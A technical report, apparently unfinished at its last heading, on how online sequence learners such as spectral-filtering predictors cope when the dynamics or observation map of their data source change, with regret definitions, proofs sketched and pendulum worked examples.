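# How Well Sequence Learners Cope When the Source of Their Data Changes, and What Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Add

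## The prediction problem and what it means for the source to change

A sequence learner is an algorithm that reads a series of observations one at a time and predicts each new one before it arrives. This task arises in weather forecasting, econometrics, robotics and language modelling. A guarantee for such a learner is a theorem that limits its total error over a long run, usually by assuming that one fixed process generates the whole series. But real processes often change. Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan (2022), in *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics*, give the example of a flying drone, which responds differently to its controls when the wind rises or it starts to rain.

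### Hidden state, dynamics and observation map

Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2025), in *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, write a fixed source of data as two equations:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t),  y_t = h(x_t).

Here x_t is the hidden state, which is everything about the system at step t that determines its future. The dynamics f move the state one step forward, and the observation map h turns the state into the observation y_t. The learner sees only the observations and knows neither f nor h. At step t, it predicts y_{t+1} from y_1, ..., y_t.

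*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pendulum filmed by a colour camera. Each frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers describe the pendulum completely: the angle of the arm and its angular velocity. The frame is therefore highly redundant, but it is also incomplete, because a still image shows where the arm is but not how fast or in which direction it is moving. A learner therefore needs earlier frames as well as the latest one to predict the next.

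Now suppose somebody changes the length of the arm, which changes the dynamics f. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) gives the angular acceleration as −(3g/2L) sin θ, where θ is the angle, g the strength of gravity and L the length. For small swings the natural frequency is √(3g/2L), so an arm of half a metre takes about 1.16 seconds per full swing, or 70 frames at 60 frames per second. An arm of one metre takes about 1.64 seconds, or 98 frames. A learner that has adapted to the short arm's period falls out of step with the long arm within a single swing.

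Suppose instead that somebody bumps the camera's tripod. The arm swings exactly as before, with the same period, but the same angle now produces a different picture, so the observation map h has changed and f has not. In *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate physical constants from film, and their theory requires a single map between image and state that holds across all the clips. They write that a static camera, fixed exposure and white balance, near-constant lighting and a uniform background all support this condition, though none of them certifies it. A change in any of these, such as a dimming lamp, can therefore disturb h.

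To allow for such changes, the two maps get a time index:

x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t),  y_t = h_t(x_t).

The source at step t is the pair (f_t, h_t), and it changes when either map differs from what it was one step earlier. A change in the observations alone doesn't show that the source has changed. The arm moves in every frame even when the source is constant, and a shove to the arm changes the state x_t but neither map.

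### Online prediction and static regret

In online prediction, the learner predicts ŷ_t at each step, then sees the true y_t, incurs a loss and updates itself. There is no separate training phase. The usual loss is the squared loss (ŷ_t − y_t)², summed over the coordinates when the observation is a vector such as a frame.

The total loss means little without something to set it against. If the observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, no learner can expect to average less than 1/4 per step, and a learner that does average 1/4 has done everything possible. The theory therefore measures a learner against a comparator: a predictor that somebody picks in hindsight, with the whole sequence on the table. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the idea with a guessing game in which every y_t is a number between 0 and 1 and the comparator is a single constant u. Static regret is the gap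 between the learner's total loss and that of the best such constant:

Regret_T = Σ_{t=1..T} (ŷ_t − y_t)² − min_u Σ_{t=1..T} (u − y_t)².

For the pendulum, the comparator would be a fixed rule instead of a fixed number, such as a formula that forecasts the next frame as a weighted sum of the last few. The definition stays the same, with the minimum taken over all rules in an agreed class. Dogariu and colleagues use a method called spectral filtering to compete against a class of linear predictors. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) explains that "static" refers to the comparator, which does not change over the run.

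A learner succeeds by this standard when its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss approaches the comparator's or beats it. In the guessing game, a learner can succeed simply by guessing 0.5 in the first round and the average of all previous numbers in each later round. Orabona proves that this learner's static regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T. For T = 1,000, that is at most about 32 in total, or 0.03 per round. The bound holds for any sequence, including one that an adversary designs to defeat the learner.

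The proof starts from the fact that the best constant for the first t numbers is their average. A learner that could include the current number in its average before guessing would do at least as well as the best constant overall. The real learner has to leave that number out, but one new number among t can move an average only by an amount of order 1/t, so its extra loss in round t is at most 4/t. Adding up 4/t over all rounds gives the logarithm. The argument requires only that the best constant in hindsight move slowly, not that the future resemble the past. That constant always moves slowly late in a long run, even when the source has just jumped.

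### Convex and curved losses

Most regret guarantees require a convex loss. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. The loss of the average of two predictions is therefore never more than the average of their losses. The tangent line at the current guess also never rises above the graph, so the loss and slope there give a lower bound on the loss of every other guess. Online gradient descent, the standard algorithm of the field, relies on this bound. After each round, it moves its guess a small step down the slope of that round's loss.

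Strong convexity is the simplest way to require that a loss be curved as well as convex. The graph must lie above a parabola that touches it at the current guess, not just above the tangent line, so the loss climbs at least quadratically on either side of its minimum. Squared loss is strongly convex, but the absolute loss |ŷ − y| is only convex because its sides are straight. A weaker condition, exp-concavity, requires e^(−αℓ) to be concave for some positive α, where ℓ is the loss. This condition matters for rules with many weights. Different sets of weights can give the same prediction, so the squared loss is flat in some directions and can't be strongly convex in the weights, but it is still exp-concave as long as predictions and observations stay bounded.

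Exploiting the curvature of the loss can make the regret bound much smaller. Orabona analyses gradient descent on the guessing game with two choices of step size. The first uses only convexity and gives a bound of 2√T. The second uses steps that shrink as 1/(2t) to exploit the curvature of the squared loss, and gives a bound of 1 + ln T. Over 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 200 and about 10. Orabona warns that a smaller upper bound does not by itself prove a lower regret.

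None of this requires the source to be simple. Convexity is a property of the loss as a function of the learner's guess or weights, so the sin θ in the pendulum's law of motion does not affect it.

### Abrupt shifts and gradual drift

In an abrupt shift, f or h changes within one step, and the source is constant before and after. In gradual drift, f or h changes slightly at every step, by at most some amount called the drift rate. The pendulum's arm could go from half a metre to one metre in either way. If someone swaps the arms between two frames, the shift is abrupt. If the arm telescopes outwards by 0.05 millimetres per frame, the source drifts for 10,000 frames, a little under three minutes of film, until the arm reaches one metre.

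Many real changes fall in between, taking, for example, fifty steps. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) records where each change starts and ends and treats the distance between those points as the change's width, which is zero for an abrupt change.

The wider literature on data streams calls these changes concept drift, which Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) define in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* as any change over time in the joint distribution of features and label. For a sequence learner, the features are the past observations and the label is the next one. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the relation between features and label does not. A change of f or h usually alters that relation, which is called real drift. Barboza and colleagues object that the standard definition does not identify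 which part of the generating process has changed, and separating f from h is one way to supply that information. Terms for kinds of drift also differ between papers. In *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data streams, "incremental" drift is a slight change at every step, and "gradual" drift is a period in which data from the old and new sources arrive mixed together.

### Why static regret misleads when the source changes

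Suppose the target is 0 for the first half of a run of T steps and 1 for the second half. A constant guess u loses u² per step in the first half and (1 − u)² per step in the second, so its total loss is (T/2)(u² + (1 − u)²). This is smallest at u = 1/2, where it equals T/4. A learner that always guesses 1/2 therefore has zero static regret and succeeds by the standard above, but it loses 1/4 at every step on a sequence that is easy to predict after seeing two numbers from each half.

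The running-average learner, which has the proven guarantee, does hardly better than that learner, which arguably nobody would deploy. Over 1,000 steps, it guesses 0 almost perfectly until the switch. It then loses the full 1 on the first step of the second half, and its average rises so slowly that on the last step, after 499 ones in a row, it guesses 0.4995. Its total loss is about 250.6, against the comparator's 250. The static regret is roughly 0.6, far below the 32 that the theorem allows, even though the learner has missed the change almost entirely.

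By contrast, a learner that guesses 0.5 once and then repeats the last number it saw loses 0.25 at the start and 1 at the switch. Its total loss is 1.25, so its static regret is about −249. Static regret ranks the learners correctly here, but a regret near zero is a reliable sign of good prediction only if the comparator itself predicts well. Repeating the last number doesn't work well on every sequence. On fair coin flips it loses 1/2 per step on average, twice as much as always guessing 1/2.

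Gradual drift has the same effect, but milder. If the target rises steadily from 0 to 1, the best constant is again 1/2, and its average loss is about 1/12 per step, however long the run. Gradu and colleagues describe the abrupt case in general terms, with one loss function for the first half and another for the second. If the losses are squared distances, the best fixed decision is the midpoint between the two optima, and its total loss grows in proportion to T. The best fixed rule for the pendulum is also a compromise between the two arm lengths, and may not suit either well.

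*Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) listed the comparison with a single static optimum as a shortcoming of standard regret bounds, and Orabona acknowledges that it is not clear that one fixed competitor is a good one for arbitrary sequences. The two main remedies are adaptive regret, which measures static regret separately on every time interval, and dynamic regret, which lets the comparator change over time.

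### The order of the analysis

Working out how much of a guarantee survives a change of source takes the following steps.

1. State the guarantee for a source that does not change, with its assumptions.
2. Identify what changed: the dynamics, the observation map or only the state.
3. Measure the change, and decide how much past data is still worth using.
4. Choose the benchmark: static, adaptive or dynamic regret.
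5. Build a learner whose adaptive regret is low.
6. Carry the fixed-source guarantee over to the changing system and compute the loss.
7. Compare abrupt shifts with gradual drift.
8. Apply the results to training data that changes over time, and then to neural sequence models that adapt within their context.
9. Separate what the results support from what remains unsettled.

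## The guarantee for a source that does not change

When the source does not change, Dogariu and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) prove that a learner's total squared error over T steps grows only as a power of log T, so its average error tends to zero. This holds even if the dynamics f and the observation map h are both nonlinear. The bound depends on a constant, Q*, which measures how hard the source is to follow from its observations alone.

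### What the theorem assumes

One triple (f, h, x_0), where x_0 is the starting state, generates the whole sequence without noise. Every state and observation has size at most R. The maps f and h are 1-Lipschitz, meaning they never move two points further apart, so two copies of the system that start close together stay close.

This condition allows marginally stable systems, in which disturbances to some part of the state neither grow nor die out. It excludes chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. A frictionless pendulum making small swings satisfies the condition in suitable units, because each time step only rotates the point given by its angle and velocity. Large swings violate it because their period depends on their height, so two pendulums released from slightly different heights gradually get out of step.

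The main theorem also assumes that each observation is a single number, such as the pendulum's angle. Dogariu and colleagues describe what changes when observations are vectors, but they concede that one of the extra factors is hard to control in their construction.

### Spectral filtering

The method grew out of work on linear systems, which have the form x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, y_t = Cx_t, where A, B and C are matrices and u_t is a known input. Such a system usually splits into independent modes. Each step multiplies a mode by a number α, its eigenvalue, so the effect of an input from s steps ago is proportional to α^s. With α = 0.5, about a thousandth of the effect remains after ten steps. With α = 0.999, more than a third remains after a thousand steps, so a learner that regresses on recent inputs needs a window of roughly a thousand inputs. Estimating A directly avoids the long window,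 but the predictions then depend on powers of A, which makes the loss non-convex.

Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Learning Linear Dynamical Systems via Spectral Filtering*, found a way around both problems. For each α between 0 and 1, take the vector

μ(α) = (1 − α)(1, α, α², ...),

which describes how the effect of an input fades. These vectors resemble one another so closely that a few directions capture nearly all of every one of them. Marsden, Dogariu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Length Generalization in Sequence Prediction via Spectral Filtering*, derive the directions by averaging the products μ(α)μ(α)ᵀ over all α. The average is a T-by-T matrix with entries

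Z_ij = 2 / ((i + j)³ − (i + j)).

This is a Hankel matrix, meaning that each entry depends only on i + j, and it does not depend on the system. Its eigenvalues shrink exponentially, so the learner keeps only the top eigenvectors, and the number it needs grows as a power of log T. These eigenvectors are the spectral filters. Each is a fixed set of weights on the past, and the learner learns only how to combine the resulting weighted sums, without estimating A, B or C. This is called improper learning because the learner competes with the best linear system but is not one itself.

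The 2017 algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best linear system with a symmetric matrix A. This guarantee holds for any sequence with bounded inputs and bounded jumps between outputs, even one that an adversary chooses. But a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so these systems cannot produce lasting oscillations with periods longer than two steps. Hazan, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Filtering for General Linear Dynamical Systems*, removed the symmetry restriction by multiplying the filters by sines and cosines and adding a window of recent inputs and outputs. Their regret is again of order √T, plus a term proportional to the total noise. In the worst case, though, the window must be as long as the hidden state has dimensions, and *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026) identifies this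 dependence as the drawback of the extension. Dogariu and colleagues needed to avoid this dependence because their proof replaces a nonlinear system with a linear one whose hidden state is enormous.

### The algorithm

Their algorithm, Observation Spectral Filtering, applies the filters to past observations, since a source of the form x_{t+1} = f(x_t) has no inputs. It predicts

ŷ_t = Σ_{j=1..m} P_j y_{t−j} + Σ_{i=1..h} σ_i^{1/4} N_i ⟨φ_i, past observations⟩,

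where φ_i is the i-th filter and σ_i its eigenvalue, and the brackets denote the weighted sum of the past under that filter. (Here h is the number of filters, not the observation map.) The learner adjusts only the weights P_j and N_i. The prediction is linear in these weights, so the squared loss is convex in them.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Before the first step, compute the top h eigenvectors of the Hankel matrix.
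2. At each step, collect the last m observations and the h filtered sums.
3. Combine them with the current weights to predict y_t.
4. Observe y_t and update the weights by online least squares.

For the last step, the theorem uses the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster. It fits the weights that minimise the squared error on all steps so far, plus a small penalty on large weights, then shrinks the resulting prediction slightly towards zero. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the size of the best weights, which can be very large. Dogariu and colleagues report that plain gradient descent performs about as well in practice.

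For small swings, the pendulum's angle exactly follows y_{t+1} = 2cos(ω)y_t − y_{t−1}, where ω is the swing's phase advance per frame in radians. At the natural frequency √(3g/2L) given earlier, a full swing takes about 70 frames with the half-metre arm and 98 with the one-metre arm. Dividing 2π by these numbers gives ω, so the coefficient 2cos(ω) is about 1.992 for the shorter arm and 1.996 for the longer one. The last two observations are therefore enough to predict this source exactly. The filters are needed for sources with components that fade slowly.

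### The proof in three steps

A large linear system can approximate the nonlinear source. We cover the space of possible states with a grid of points, so that every state lies within ε of some grid point, and replace f with a rule that sends each grid point to the grid point nearest to its image under f. We then represent the current grid point by a vector with a 1 in that point's position and 0 everywhere else. Applying the rule means multiplying this vector by a fixed matrix A′, and multiplying it by a second fixed matrix C′ gives the observation.

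Because f never increases distances, each step adds at most ε to the gap between the true state and the approximate one. The gap after t steps is therefore at most about tε, and the errors over T steps add up to at most about T²ε/2. If f could stretch distances by even one per cent per step, the errors could grow exponentially. The linear system needs up to (2R/ε)^d dimensions for a state with d coordinates, but the learner never builds it, so its size does not add to the learner's computation.

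The algorithm's filters handle real eigenvalues between 0 and 1 − ρ, and the recent observations handle any eigenvalue, real or complex, of magnitude at most 1 − γ, where ρ and γ are small positive numbers with ρ < γ. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 is also harmless, because it contributes a constant that vanishes when the learner predicts the change from one observation to the next. The algorithm handles complex eigenvalues with magnitude near 1 badly, because they produce oscillations that hardly fade.

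An observer removes them. This is a device from control theory, due to David Luenberger, that runs a copy of the linear system and corrects it with each new observation:

x̃_{t+1} = Ax̃_t + G(y_t − Cx̃_t).

The gap between the true state and the copy then evolves as e_{t+1} = (A − GC)e_t. If the whole state can eventually be determined from the observations, a suitable matrix G can move the eigenvalues of A − GC into the region that the algorithm handles. If the observer starts from the same state as the linear system, it still reproduces the system's output exactly. It also takes past observations as inputs, so the filters can be applied to them.

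**Competing with the observer.** The observer is used only in the proof. Online least squares guarantees that the learner's loss exceeds that of the best such observer by at most a power of log T, plus a start-up term. As the grid gets finer, the observer's error tends to zero. The learner's predictions do not depend on the grid, so the bound on its regret against a nearly perfect observer becomes a bound on its total loss.

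### The learnability constant Q*

Using G to move the eigenvalues of A − GC can make its eigenvectors nearly parallel. An error can then grow enormously before it fades, even when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors. Its condition number, ‖H‖·‖H⁻¹‖, equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows as they become nearly parallel. Q* is the smallest condition number that any choice of G achieves while placing all the eigenvalues in the permitted region. For a nonlinear source, Q* is the limit of this value as the grid gets finer.

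If N eigenvalues have to move, log Q* is roughly proportional to N, provided that these eigenvalues are well separated and all show up clearly in the observations. Physical systems that satisfy detailed balance, meaning that in equilibrium every transition is as frequent as its reverse, have linear descriptions with real eigenvalues. None of these eigenvalues has to move, so Q* stays bounded by a constant.

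The theorem is useful only if Q* is finite. A deterministic rule on finitely many grid points must eventually cycle, and a cycle of length n has n eigenvalues spread around the unit circle. If the cycles lengthen as the grid gets finer, Q* can grow without limit. Dogariu and colleagues point out that the algorithm would also match any better linear approximation of the same sequence, so an infinite Q* for this grid construction does not prove that the source is unlearnable.

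### The loss bound and the segment cost

With suitable numbers of filters and recent observations, the theorem gives

Σ_{t=1..T} (ŷ_t − y_t)² ≤ O( R² log³(RQ*T/γ)/γ + R² log(Q*)/ρ ).

If T rises from a thousand to a million while everything else stays the same, the right-hand side grows at most eightfold, so the bound on the average loss falls by a factor of at least 125. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it gives the rate of learning but not the number of errors.

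Let L be the total loss that a learner incurs while learning one fixed source from scratch. For this algorithm, L is at most the right-hand side above. The bound holds for any starting state of size at most R, so it also covers a learner that restarts in the middle of a run. The extension to changing sources uses L for these restarts.

A useful comparison is the rule that repeats the last observation, which has a loss bound of order R²Q*/ρ against an observer of this kind. The algorithm's bound has a power of log Q* in place of Q*, which makes it much smaller when Q* is in the millions but hardly any smaller when Q* is near 1.

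The term with 1/ρ accounts for a start-up period, and it may be too pessimistic. Dogariu and colleagues used fitted linear models to estimate ρ at 0.00168 for the Lorenz system and 0.00477 for a double pendulum, which implies start-up times of roughly 600 and 210 steps. In their experiments, however, learning often began immediately.

In the linear version of the theorem, disturbances add a term to the guarantee proportional to (Q*/ρ)² times the sum of their squares, so the dependence on Q* is no longer logarithmic. Tsiamis and Pappas (2020), in *Online Learning of the Kalman Filter with Logarithmic Regret*, study linear systems with Gaussian noise, where even a predictor that knows the system perfectly has a total loss proportional to T. They therefore compare the learner with the Kalman filter, the optimal predictor when the system is known, and prove that the regret grows only as a power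 of log T.

### A source that is expensive to learn

Suppose a source repeats a fixed list of d numbers forever. Dogariu and colleagues call this a permutation system because the dynamics only shift the position in the list. Its d eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, and nearly all of them are complex, so the observer has to move almost all of them. Q* is then at least of order 2^d, and log Q* grows in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors.

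Some of this loss is unavoidable, since no learner can repeat a list it has not seen. But the loss bound grows roughly as d³, whereas a learner that knew d could wait for one period and then copy it, with a loss proportional to d. In an experiment with d = 16, the original form of spectral filtering made no progress. Adding filters over past observations let the algorithm learn, but it needed very many steps to bring the loss to zero.

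The observation map alone can also make a source hard to predict. Dogariu and colleagues sketch a system in which f only advances a counter and h outputs successive bits from a cryptographic generator with a hidden seed. If the generator is secure, no efficient predictor does appreciably better than guessing until a full period has passed.

### The Lorenz experiment

The main experiment uses the Lorenz system, a simplified model of the atmosphere from 1963:

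ẋ₁ = 10(x₂ − x₁),  ẋ₂ = x₁(28 − x₃) − x₂,  ẋ₃ = x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃.

With these constants the system is chaotic. Nearby trajectories separate, so f is not 1-Lipschitz and the theorem does not apply. Dogariu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the test as evidence that the method also works in cases the proof does not cover.

They simulated the equations in time steps of 0.01 and ran each method on 12 random seeds. In the fully observed version, the learner saw all three coordinates. In the partially observed version, it saw one random weighted sum of them. They compared four methods:

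- spectral filtering, with 24 filters and the latest observation
- a linear observer with a 64-dimensional hidden state, fitted directly by gradient descent
- extended dynamic mode decomposition (eDMD), which adds 20 nonlinear functions of each observation and fits linear dynamics to the enlarged set
- a combination that applies spectral filtering to the same enlarged set

Spectral filtering learned to predict the next observation in both versions. Training the directly fitted observer was unstable, and eDMD could not handle partial observation. The combination did best in the fully observed version. Dogariu and colleagues write that it beat eDMD with fewer parameters, but their formulas give 1,725 parameters for the combination and 598 for eDMD, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

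These results are for prediction one step ahead, which is a modest test when the state changes little between steps. When the learners had to continue the sequence from their own predictions, plain spectral filtering consistently diverged. Dogariu and colleagues suspect that online training is the cause, because it keeps adapting the weights to the current part of the trajectory and may lose what the learner picked up earlier. The equations stayed fixed throughout every run, so the experiment did not test how the learners handle a change of source.

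### Results from 2026

Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026), in *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, improve the guarantee for linear systems. Their bounds depend on k, the number of difficult modes, which are roughly those that neither fade quickly nor have a real eigenvalue between −1 and 1. Their algorithm combines spectral filters with recent inputs and k recent outputs. Its total loss grows as k² log³(k) log³(T), and its number of weights is proportional to k up to logarithmic factors. For the algorithm of Dogariu and colleagues, the loss grows as about N³ and the number of weights as about N², where N is the number of difficult eigenvalues. Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that for any predictor that combines fewer than k fixed filters with bounded weights, there is a system on which its average error does not approach zero.

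In a test on a system with 503 hidden dimensions and k = 3, every method had 16 weights. Over the last 10,000 of 200,000 steps, the new algorithm's normalised error was at most 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ on each of five seeds. The error of spectral filtering alone never fell below 5.2 × 10⁻³.

This result does not replace the nonlinear theorem, because it requires a linear, noiseless system that starts from a zero state and receives inputs the learner can see. A pendulum swinging freely after release does not qualify. Ran-Milo and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Hazan and Marsden that extends spectral filtering to complex eigenvalues, but they note that the regret of this extension grows in proportion to T. Both their own theorem and the nonlinear one require a source that never changes.

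### Where the proof uses a fixed source

Dogariu and colleagues prove their bound only for data from a fixed source. They expect a regret guarantee to hold for arbitrary data, but they do not prove one. One part of the argument, the comparison between the learner and the best fixed observer, is already a regret guarantee that holds for any bounded sequence. After the source changes, however, there may be no fixed observer that predicts well. Marsden and colleagues construct modified filters that can learn only a select class of linear systems with changing dynamics.

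The nonlinear proof relies on a fixed source at the following points.

1. The linear approximation uses one matrix A′ for f and one matrix C′ for h. Its error estimate compares the true state with the approximate state under the same f at every step.
2. The observer uses a single correction matrix G. Its error follows e_{t+1} = (A − GC)e_t only while A and C still describe the source, and a change in either adds a new error at each step.
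3. Q* belongs to one pair (f, h). A new pair has its own Q*, which may be much larger or infinite.
4. The comparator is one set of weights for the whole run. For the pendulum, no single coefficient is right for both arms, since one needs 1.992 and the other 1.996.
5. Online least squares gives the first step as much weight as the latest one, so data from an old source continue to influence the fit after the source has changed.
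6. The bound on regret becomes a bound on total loss only because the comparator's own loss tends to zero, which need not happen when the source changes.
7. The start-up cost, of order R² log(Q*)/ρ, appears once. After a change, the observer's state no longer matches the source, and the learner may have to pay that cost again.

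## Identifying what changed: the dynamics, the observation map or the state

How much of the fixed-source guarantee still holds after a change depends on which part of the source changed. If only the state is disturbed, a predictor that already fits the source recovers once its memory holds only observations made after the disturbance. A change in the dynamics usually makes the predictor's weights wrong until the learner fits new ones. After a change in the observation map, the predictor may recover as it does from a disturbance to the state, or it may need new weights.

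### A cosine under three kinds of change

The small-swing pendulum with amplitude 1 produces the observations y_t = cos(ωt). The rule ŷ_{t+1} = 2cos(ω)y_t − y_{t−1} predicts them exactly, because cos((t+1)ω) + cos((t−1)ω) = 2cos(ω)cos(tω) for every t. With ω = π/3, the coefficient 2cos(ω) equals 1, so the rule subtracts the previous observation from the latest one. The observations repeat every six steps: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5.

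Suppose the sensor's gain doubles just before step 6, which changes h. Or suppose the frequency rises to π/2 from step 6 on, which changes f. Here is how the old rule does in each case.

| Step | Gain doubles: observed | Gain doubles: predicted | Frequency rises: observed | Frequency rises: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
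| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new gain causes two errors, with a total squared loss of 1.25. From step 8 the rule is exact again, because both of its inputs come from the new sensor and doubling every term of a correct equation leaves it correct. The loss is at most 2 no matter when the gain doubles, and the learner does not need to relearn the rule.

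The new frequency causes errors until the learner corrects the coefficient. The right coefficient is now 0, but the rule still uses 1, so its squared loss is 1 at every other step, or about 500 in total over the next 1,000 steps. For a general change from ω to ω′, the error is 2(cos ω′ − cos ω)y_t, and the squared loss averages 2(cos ω′ − cos ω)² per step.

A shove, like the new gain, causes at most two errors, because every sinusoid of frequency ω follows the same rule, whatever its height and phase. If the shove lands exactly on a frame, it causes only one, because at that frame it has changed the arm's velocity but not yet its angle.

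A lasting error can add little loss. Swapping the pendulum's half-metre arm for the one-metre arm moves the coefficient only from 1.992 to 1.996, and at unit amplitude, keeping the old coefficient then adds a loss of about 8 millionths per frame. Doubling the gain adds a total loss of about 1, averaged over the moments at which it could happen. Keeping the old coefficient would take some 120,000 frames, or about 33 minutes of film at 60 frames per second, to add as much.

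### Observation changes that require new weights

Doubling the gain does unusually little harm. If the sensor instead adds a constant c to every reading, the old rule makes an error of c(2 − 2cos ω) at every later step. A learner that predicts the change from one observation to the next avoids this error. Distorting the signal is worse. If the sensor starts to report the cube of the angle, the observations become (3cos(ωt) + cos(3ωt))/4, which contains two frequencies. An exact linear rule then generally needs four past observations, so two weights are not enough.

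With several sensors, the weights in the rule are matrices: y_{t+1} = P_1 y_t + P_2 y_{t−1}. Suppose the readings change from y_t to My_t, where M is an invertible matrix. The correct weights become MP_1M⁻¹ and MP_2M⁻¹. These equal the old weights when M multiplies every reading by the same number, but usually not when M swaps or mixes readings from different sensors. A learner that knows only the observation map h has changed can estimate M and calculate the new weights from the old ones. For d sensors, M has d² entries, whereas a rule that uses m past observations has md² weights.

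### Why the outputs may not reveal which part changed

To use that shortcut, the learner has to know that h changed and f did not. The observations alone often can't settle this. Take a linear source x_{t+1} = Ax_t, y_t = Cx_t, choose any invertible matrix S, and describe the state by z_t = Sx_t instead. Then

z_{t+1} = (SAS⁻¹)z_t,  y_t = (CS⁻¹)z_t.

The pair (SAS⁻¹, CS⁻¹) has different dynamics and a different observation map from (A, C), but it produces exactly the same outputs.

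If S halves every coordinate, SAS⁻¹ is still A, but CS⁻¹ is 2C. A sensor with doubled gain then gives the same readings as the original sensor measuring a pendulum that swings twice as far. Someone who sees only the readings can't tell whether the gain doubled or a shove doubled the swing. The same ambiguity arises when both maps change. If the source jumps from (A, C) to (SAS⁻¹, CS⁻¹) while the physical state stays at x, the output j steps later is CA^jS⁻¹x. The old source would produce the same output if something had moved its state from x to S⁻¹x.

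A lasting change of frequency can be distinguished from a new gain or a shove, because A and SAS⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, and for the cosine these determine ω. Its physical cause may still be unclear. The half-metre arm, a uniform rod, takes about 1.16 seconds per swing. If the camera speeds up from 60 to about 85 frames per second, that swing fills about 98 frames, the same number as the one-metre arm's swing at the old speed. Since f moves the state forward by one frame, this counts as a change of dynamics, even though the pendulum itself hasn't changed.

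The ambiguity doesn't make it harder to predict the next observation, because sources with the same outputs have the same best predictor. It matters when an engineer must decide what to repair, or when a learner is designed to keep one map and relearn the other.

### Changes that leave no trace

A change in the dynamics can also have no effect on the observations. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. In their main example, a robot's control policy sends a command to each motor, and a fault multiplies one motor's command by a factor below 1. If the policy always sends that motor a command of zero, the command stays zero and the robot moves as before.

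If the robot's policy never reaches a combination of state and action where the new dynamics differ from the old, its trajectories have the same probability distribution under both. Nguyen and Huynh show that no statistic computed from those trajectories can then distinguish the new dynamics from the old, however many trajectories the robot collects with that policy.

The same argument applies to a source without actions. Suppose somebody puts a peg in the pendulum's path at 30 degrees while the arm is swinging through only 10. The dynamics have changed, but they agree with the old ones at every state the arm visits, so a predictor remains as accurate as before. Weeks later, a shove sends the arm into the peg. A learner that assumes the change happened when its errors began will attribute them to the shove rather than the peg.

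Finding a dormant change requires an intervention, which a sequence learner that only observes cannot make. Nguyen and Huynh's method sends short test commands that each excite one motor, and compares the response with the one predicted for a fault in that motor. They tested it on simulated robots with at most one fault each. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it detected 75 per cent of faults, against 8.5 per cent for randomly chosen tests. On a humanoid, it detected only 16.5 per cent, while a simpler Bayesian method detected 24 per cent. Nguyen and Huynh also cite earlier work in which sufficiently varied interventions identify linear systems that passive observation leaves ambiguous.

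### How far a drifting source departs from a frozen copy

Under gradual drift, it is useful to compare the real source with a frozen copy that starts from the same state x_s at step s but always keeps the maps f_s and h_s. A fixed-source guarantee applies to the copy, so the gap between the two sets of observations measures how far the real data are from the data the guarantee covers. The three upper bounds below are this report's own.

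Let δ be the drift rate, meaning that a drifting map's value at any fixed state changes by at most δ per step. As in the theorem of Dogariu and colleagues, neither f nor h ever increases the distance between two points.

If only h drifts, the source and its copy pass through the same states. After j steps, the two observation maps differ by at most jδ at any state, so the observations differ by at most

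jδ.

If only f drifts, the states separate. Let e_j be the gap between them after j steps, with e_0 = 0. In the next step, the source applies f_{s+j} and the copy applies f_s. These maps differ by at most jδ, and f_s does not widen the existing gap, so e_{j+1} ≤ e_j + jδ. Adding up the terms gives

e_j ≤ δ(0 + 1 + ... + (j−1)) = δj(j−1)/2,

or about δj²/2. The observation map does not widen the gap either, so the same bound holds for the observations.

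If f also contracts, bringing any two states closer by a factor a below 1, old gaps shrink while new ones form. The recursion becomes e_{j+1} ≤ ae_j + jδ. Each new term is at most jδ, and the geometric series 1 + a + a² + ... sums to 1/(1−a), so

e_j ≤ jδ/(1−a).

With δ = 0.001 and j = 100, the bound is 0.1 when only h drifts, about 5 when non-expansive dynamics drift, and 1 when the drifting dynamics contract by a factor of 0.9. If every observation has size at most 1, two observations can't differ by more than 2, so the bound for non-expansive dynamics is uninformative after about 64 steps. The bound for a drifting observation map remains useful for 2,000 steps. Contraction helps only when it is strong enough for the length of the stretch. With a = 0.99 and the same 100 steps, the contraction bound is 10, but the non-expansive bound of about 5 still applies and is tighter.

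The quadratic growth is real, not a product of loose algebra. With each frame, the telescoping pendulum lengthens by 0.05 millimetres and swings a little more slowly, so it falls further and further behind a pendulum that stays half a metre long. If we ignore the small change in the height of its swing, it lags by about 0.6 degrees of phase after one swing of 70 frames and by about 60 degrees, roughly a hundred times as much, after ten swings.

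These gaps are for a copy that never sees the real observations. A one-step predictor's errors can be much smaller because it sees them, and deriving a total loss from the gaps requires a separate argument.

### Old data in the predictor's memory

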